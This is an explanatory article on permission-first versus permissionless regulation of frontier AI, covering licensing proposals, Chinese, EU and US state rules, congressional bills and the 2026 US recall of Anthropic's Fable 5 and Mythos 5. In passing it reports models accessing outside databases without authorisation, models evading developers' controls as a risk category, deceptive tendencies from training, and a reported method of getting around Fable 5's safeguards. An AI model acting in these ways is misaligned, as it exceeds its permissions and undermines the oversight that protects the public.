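# Permission-first and permissionless regimes for deploying advanced AI

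## What are permission-first and permissionless regimes?

A government can deal with the dangers of a new product before or after it reaches the public. Most governments act beforehand with new medicines, so a company may not sell a drug until an authority has studied the trials and approved it. With new software they mostly act after release, when courts, regulators or legislators step in if a program does damage. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and companies have argued over which approach suits frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

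Under a permission-first regime, nobody may release a product until an authority has approved it or its maker. Under a permissionless regime, anyone may release a product without prior approval, and courts and governments respond afterwards through liability, enforcement or new rules. Lawyers and economists often use the Latin terms *ex ante*, meaning before release, and *ex post*, meaning after it.

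The two regimes differ in who has to prove something as well as in timing. In a permission-first regime, the developer must convince the authority that the product is safe enough, and the product stays off the market while there is doubt. In a permissionless regime, the product stays on sale unless an injured person shows in court that it caused the injury, or the state shows that someone broke a rule. The two regimes may well reach the same result where evidence is plentiful. They reach different results when little is known about the product, as is usually the case with a new AI model.

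### The range between them

Most real systems mix the two. The table runs roughly from the loosest rule to the strictest.

| Rule | What the developer must do before release | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Nothing | General law applies, such as the law of fraud |
| Liability | Nothing, though care pays | Injured people sue for damages |
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans or test results | The state punishes silence and false statements |
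| Notification | Tell an authority that a release is coming | The authority can prepare but cannot stop it |
| Notification with a power to block | Tell the authority and wait | The release goes ahead unless the authority objects |
| Regulatory sandbox | Join a supervised trial under relaxed or adapted rules | The trial limits the time and the number of users |
| Licence for the firm | Show that the organisation is fit to operate | The authority can withdraw the licence |
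| Approval of each model | Show that this model is safe enough | No release without a yes |
| Ban | No route exists | Any release is an offence |

The first four rows are permissionless, and the last four require permission or refuse it outright. Notification with a power to block falls between them because the check comes before release, but the burden is on the authority to find a reason to block it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the fullest form of model-by-model approval "approval regulation", in which a licence depends on tests the maker must carry out first.

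A rule's place in the table is a poor guide to how much it burdens developers. Unlimited liability could deter a small developer more than having to get a licence that takes a week. The rows can also be combined. Patients can sue the maker of an approved drug, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regimes in many fields exist alongside liability and self-regulation.

### False approval and false refusal

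The driving test is a permission-first rule familiar to most adults. An examiner can make a false approval by passing a dangerous driver, or a false refusal by failing a safe one. A false approval may put a cyclist in hospital. The local paper can name the cyclist, and the decision can be traced to the examiner who signed the form. After a false refusal, the learner takes the bus for another three months and perhaps turns down a job across town. Nobody complains to the paper, and the examiner never learns of the mistake because the learner had no chance to show safe driving on the road.

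People usually blame a regulator more for letting a dangerous product through than for holding a safe one back, because releasing a dangerous product produces evidence of the mistake, while refusing a safe one prevents that evidence from arising. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore lean towards refusing, even where refusals do more damage in total. Winter and Bullock (2026) give nuclear power as an example in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. They think that regulation made nuclear energy expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear energy would have prevented. The estimate is rough, but even if it is close, nobody could identify which people died for this reason.

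With AI, a refusal or delay is less likely to go unchallenged, because the developer is a large company that knows exactly what a delay costs it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers earn back a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A developer that is refused permission will protest the same day, but most of the people who would have used the model for something good won't, because they don't know that they would have used it.

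Permissionless regimes also let dangerous products onto the market, where they stay until someone can prove the harm. And they keep some safe products off the market, because companies fear lawsuits.

### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, based a policy doctrine on the term "permissionless". In *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer 2016; first published in 2014), he begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they develop and deploy their inventions. He argues that the law should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default, and that anyone who wants to stop one must make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm.

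Thierer argues that policy based on worst-case scenarios also prevents the best ones, leaving the public with fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. In his view, people learn what a technology does and how to live with it largely by using it and sometimes making mistakes. When problems appear, he argues, social norms, education, self-regulation and the enforcement of existing law nearly always deal with them better than top-down regulation. His examples include the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in 2013 ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test.

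Thierer accepts that learning by mistakes works when the mistakes are small enough to learn from. He allows for precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things governments rightly restrict. He also wants a cost-benefit analysis before any such rule. Permissionless innovation is milder than its name suggests in other ways too. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), he observed that its defenders rarely call for abolishing any law or agency, and mostly mean "don't rush to regulate". The term also refers only to government permission. A firm may still need a private licence or contract, as *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”* (Truth on the Market, 2014) explained.

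Thierer argues against the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that the law should hold back innovations until their developers can prove they will cause no harm. Few supporters of the principle would accept that version, which would stop nearly everything. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments instead agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Winter and Bullock describe the European Union's version as weighing the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. They reject the extreme form of the principle because it ignores the costs of regulating. They also doubt that the chance of catastrophe is enough to justify it for AI, since a powerful model might prevent a pandemic or a war, and since authoritarian states would continue the research anyway.

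Both camps allow for precaution against irreversible catastrophe, but they disagree about cases where its probability is unknown. The Rio wording was written for these cases, while Thierer's list of conditions for precaution also includes high probability and immediacy. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Under Thierer's criteria, the irreversible and catastrophic nature of the harm would favor precaution, but its unclear likelihood and timing would count against it.

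### Proposals to license AI, from 2023

At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. In the softer written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted a regime like the FDA's. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, told senators that the country needed licensing with guarantees of security before deployment. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts this and gives a detailed design for such a system. Libertarian writers, including Thierer, quickly opposed licensing.

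In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley turned the idea of licensing AI into a legislative outline. The framework, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, would have required companies that develop models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have had to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The senators also wanted victims to be able to sue, so their plan added liability to the permission requirement.

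Participants in this debate used "licence" to mean different things. Altman meant a licence to develop and release models, while the senators meant a licence for companies. In a commentary on the framework, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, switched from discussing licences for "AI software" to discussing licences for firms within two sentences. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used the word in another sense when it told the developer Anthropic that it needed a special licence under export-control law to distribute two of its models worldwide or share them with foreigners.

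Licences differ in what they cover. A licence for the firm resembles a banking licence, in that the authority judges the organisation, which may then release what it likes within the rules. A licence for the training run comes well before deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argues that a licence to deploy may not be enough for very dangerous models, because someone can steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. A licence to develop could require strong security and a risk assessment before each new training run.

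A regime can also require permission for internal use. A developer might use an unreleased model for its own research or to trade in financial markets, and a rule about public release would not cover either use. Ball expects the leading developers to devote a large share of their computing power to such internal work, with models helping to build better models.

A developer can release a model to the public in two ways, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats as separate gates. It can offer access to a model that runs on its own computers, or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. The developer can recall the first kind of model, meaning withdraw it after release, but cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download. Permission can also attach to a particular use, so that a model needs no approval for drafting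 letters but does for helping to diagnose patients.

### Regulating models, uses or firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare three of these targets and argue for regulating the firm. Their case against regulating models rests on the difficulty of defining which models a law should cover. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation when it is run, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A law could instead cover models with dangerous capabilities, but that would give developers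 a reason not to look for those capabilities.

Rules on uses have a different weakness. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive, its users can hardly detect this, let alone correct it. Such rules also apply very widely. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, could require an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

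Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative covers any firm that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI, which in the United States would mean five to ten companies. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking than drugs, because a developer keeps running and changing its models after release. Regulators can judge a drug as a product because nothing its maker does after it leaves the factory normally makes it more dangerous. With banks, they watch the company itself, since a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

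The spending test decides which firms the rules cover but leaves open what the rules require. A covered firm might need only a safety plan, or it might need a licence. The test will also miss some firms. Ball notes that a capability which takes enormous computing power today will take far less within 6 to 18 months. He uses this as an argument against thresholds for models, but it also means that smaller firms will reach the same capability while spending too little to be covered. In their case, the danger comes from the model, regardless of who made it.

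### From one row of the table to another

Proposals since 2023 fall in different rows of the table. The Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024) describes a proposal by four senators, led by Mitt Romney, for federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have required a federal evaluation of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and fined developers $1 million for each day they deployed one without it, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

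Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants outside testers to examine the largest models and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 his company thought the risks were too unclear for binding rules and settled on disclosure. He attributes the change to new evidence, above all the skill of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview at finding weaknesses in computer systems. That same month, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, repeated its authors' earlier warnings against licensing before release but called on Congress to pass a law on the safety of frontier models with clear standards and open procedures.

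It is unclear which regime copes better with hard-to-reverse harm, meaning damage that continues, or that nobody can repair, after the product that caused it is gone. A permissionless regime relies entirely on acting afterwards, and recalling a product does little against such harm. A permission-first regime helps only if the authority can recognise the danger in advance.

The other question is what should move a system between the two regimes. Amodei changed his position based on his own reading of the evidence, and a legislature could do the same, though slowly and after debate. It could also write triggers into the law, which are observable conditions, set in advance, that tighten or loosen the rules. Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold off on heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later. This would preserve what economists call option value,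 the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The plan depends on governments being able to change course in time, but Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place and that building a competent authority takes years.

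## Which rules govern the release of advanced AI today?

Of the three main AI jurisdictions, only China has a standing rule requiring companies to pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public. The European Union lets developers release the largest models without prior approval, but since August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to demand that they withdraw one. The United States has no federal statute on the release of frontier models, but the Trump administration has acted through Executive Order 14409 and its 2026 restrictions on particular models. Three states have passed disclosure laws, and members of Congress have proposed stricter rules.

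### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and they exempt research and internal use. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators take this to include nearly any public chatbot.

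In practice, filing works as an approval rather than a notification, because officials test the service themselves and can decline to accept the filing. A technical document from 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets the pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

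The document lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. Nearly all concern the content of a model's answers, so Chinese approval is weak evidence on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It publishes the names of the services it accepts, but not how many it rejects or how long reviews take, so the evidence on delay is anecdotal. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, although the rules were unfinished for most of that time. In July 2024 an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review for unclear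 reasons and that the process took months.

If illegal content appears after release, the provider must remove it, correct the model and report the matter. The authorities can also order the provider to suspend the service. The duty to file applies to public services, so as the measures are worded, a company that only publishes a model's weights for download does not have to file, even though nobody can recall those weights later.

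### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates models and uses separately. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, but doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. It must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

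These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Those measures can include restricting a model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

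The Commission's AI Office relies heavily on the companies to define what the rules mean. Martino Lena points out that developers still decide in part what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose that they made these decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Either change would help the AI Office judge models but would not give it a say in whether they are released.

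The Act comes closer to a permission-first regime in its rules on uses. Since February 2025 it has banned a few outright, such as social scoring. For high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, it requires a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before the system goes on sale. But for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider carries out this assessment itself and signs a declaration. Providers need an outside body's approval mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices.

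Even the EU's rules for high-risk AI are not yet in force. The rules for stand-alone high-risk uses were due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, so the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### AI sandboxes in law

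The AI Act also obliges every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox for AI, alone or with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the omnibus pushed it back too. A company in a sandbox develops and tests its system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority, which can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. The authority cannot fine a participant that follows its guidance in good faith, but the participant remains liable to anyone it injures. At the end, the participant receives a report that it can use in its conformity assessment.

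In the United States, Utah created an AI sandbox in 2024, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 allows trials of up to 36 months. These programmes relax state rules for participants, while European sandboxes mostly prepare companies to meet the full rules later. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal waiver scheme, which Congress has not passed.

These measures have little effect on frontier models. The European scheme gives priority to small companies and covers particular systems, such as a tool for sorting job applications. Waivers add little in the United States, where few rules would stop a developer from releasing a general-purpose model.

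### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but only California's is in force as of December 2026. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, *Navigating a National Patchwork*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its disclosure and whistleblower rules also take effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety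 Law*, 2026).

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three laws clause by clause. All three apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

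A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments and what outside testers did. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

Officials do not have to read the transparency report before the model is released, and they cannot refuse the release. The legal limit comes from the developer's own framework. A company breaks the law if it deploys a model above a level of risk that its framework rules out, so a company that commits to less faces a weaker limit.

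After release, the developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent danger to life, the deadline is 24 hours in all three states. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. According to a press release from the California State Senate, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. The New York law doesn't give injured people a right to sue under the law.

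In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have gone further than California by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced most of the bill with California's language.

Illinois comes closest to requiring registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. The state therefore knows who is building frontier models, but filing involves no judgment on whether a model is safe. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied with the framework requirements and done what it said it would. This audit doesn't judge whether a model is safe either, but it is more than California requires.

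Supporters of these laws defend their light requirements as a way to learn. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma: regulating early may entrench bad policy, but regulating late may leave people exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that during the law's first year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorisation. A disclosure law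 can document such incidents and perhaps make developers more careful, but it gives the state no power to block a model's release.

The state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to limit state AI rules that the administration considers excessive. When KPMG updated its comparison in August 2026, it was unclear whether the administration would challenge these three laws.

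### The bills in Congress

None of the bills described here is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

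The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since it was first drafted. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It came from a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. The narrower July bill would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*).

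Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and in whether a model needs approval before release.

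Under the revised FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would evaluate models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a dangerous model without a fixed standard to measure it against, so it would probably still have to show that the model was dangerous.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The bill also relies on independent organisations for testing, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is the only one of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, and they say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

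The SAFE AI Act exists only as a discussion draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It is the only one of the three proposals with sponsors from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them internally or to the public. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. After deployment, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

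One clause would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, regulate more than release. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues rate the draft as the strongest of the three but consider the timetable its biggest problem. The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, developers could release models without the new tests until the summer of 2028.

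Other senators have proposed narrower or blunter measures. John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI Kill Switch Act on 16 September 2026, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A kill switch works once a model is running, and by itself would not let anyone decide whether the model is released. Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligent AI, the last row of the range. Senators told the outlet that none of these bills was about to advance.

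### What the developers propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want federal rules, and both have put forward versions of their own.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint includes a gate before release, assessments by private firms, and liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption. In its marked-up copy, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found weak points in each. The gate depends on CAISI and would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Private assessment would require building a new industry to serve only about five frontier developers, whose models the government might test faster and more independently. The blueprint states liability as a single principle, so legislators would still have to write a standard that courts could apply.

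In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Amodei had endorsed a government power to block releases four months earlier, and the draft set limits on that power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, were foreseeable and imminent. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay the evaluators, who would be registered with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger. The bill would also override some state laws.

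The figures are the same as in the state laws, but California uses them to determine which risks a company must write about, while Anthropic's draft would use them to determine how bad a danger must be before the government may refuse. The word "imminent" makes that test harder to meet. A model that made it much easier to design a pathogen might not meet it until somebody was about to use the pathogen.

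Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as the policy the company had openly advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after further criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

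### Between the two regimes

| Rules | Before release | Who can say no in advance | After release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing | The CAC | Orders to correct or suspend | In force since August 2023 |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Notify, test, reduce risks | Nobody | Commission can demand changes or withdrawal, and fine | Enforceable since August 2026 |
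| EU, high-risk uses | Conformity assessment | An outside body in some cases, otherwise only the provider | Monitoring, fines, withdrawal | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California | Publish framework and report | Nobody | Incident reports, penalties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish framework and report; file statement | Nobody | Incident reports, penalties | From January 2027 |
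| Illinois | As in New York, with yearly audits | Nobody, on safety grounds | Incident reports, penalties | From January 2027, in part January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation | Commerce Department | Power to block | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent testing and approval | Commerce Department | Power to block | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing against standards | Commerce Secretary | Emergency halt, penalties, liability | Discussion draft |

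Most of the rules in force fall between the two pure regimes. California's law is the closest to permissionless, but a developer must still publish its safety plan and test results before release. The EU's rules for large models go further than notification because the Commission can intervene, but developers don't have to wait for it before releasing a model. China requires permission, but this mainly concerns the content of public services.

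Under the EU and Californian rules, a developer whose model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems must assess and document the danger, but may then release the model without official approval. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the Commission can still have it withdrawn from the European market. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can fine the company but cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

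## What happened when the US government began holding back AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the Trump administration kept the newest models of two American companies from the general public. No statute covered such releases, so it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before its launch. The two cases allow a rough comparison of acting after release and acting before it.

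### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

Anthropic was the first to hold back a model, and it did so by choice. In April 2026 it shared Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions, called Project Glasswing, warning that the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software to distribute more widely (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Members were supposed to use the model to defend computer systems. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

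The White House then prepared an executive order on the security of such models. The May plan included a 90-day window for government testing, but President Trump scrapped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, cut the window to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, tells agencies to build a classified test of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get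 the model next. Those partners get the model before the public does, so a developer that follows every step could wait more than a month to release it publicly.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause says the order gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if a major developer stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find dangers.

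### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that blocked many requests about hacking and biology, passing them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

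According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal method of defeating the safeguards, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by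 midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

The government sent the letter because it had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

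Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who could decide to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June.

That day the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all of them American companies or federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards appropriate for this group. The department lifted the remaining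 controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks these commitments. These conditions put Anthropic in much the same position as a licence holder.

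Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the commitments the company made as the recall ended, including more checking before release. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers will help them test both. The company will also report significant weaknesses quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

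For the technical fix, Anthropic trained a new filter to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

It is less clear that the repair removed much danger. Anthropic tested other models, including several of its own weaker ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. All this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, but the Commerce Department has published no evidence to the contrary.

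### The GPT-5.6 hold

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. Instead it began with a preview for around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement used milder language, saying that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had shared their names with the government. Altman called the arrangement "bad news" and not quite the best process.

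The hold was short. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. During the preview, OpenAI continued testing the model and consulting its partners.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market. At a House hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). His answer makes it hard to call the government's requests voluntary.

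### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

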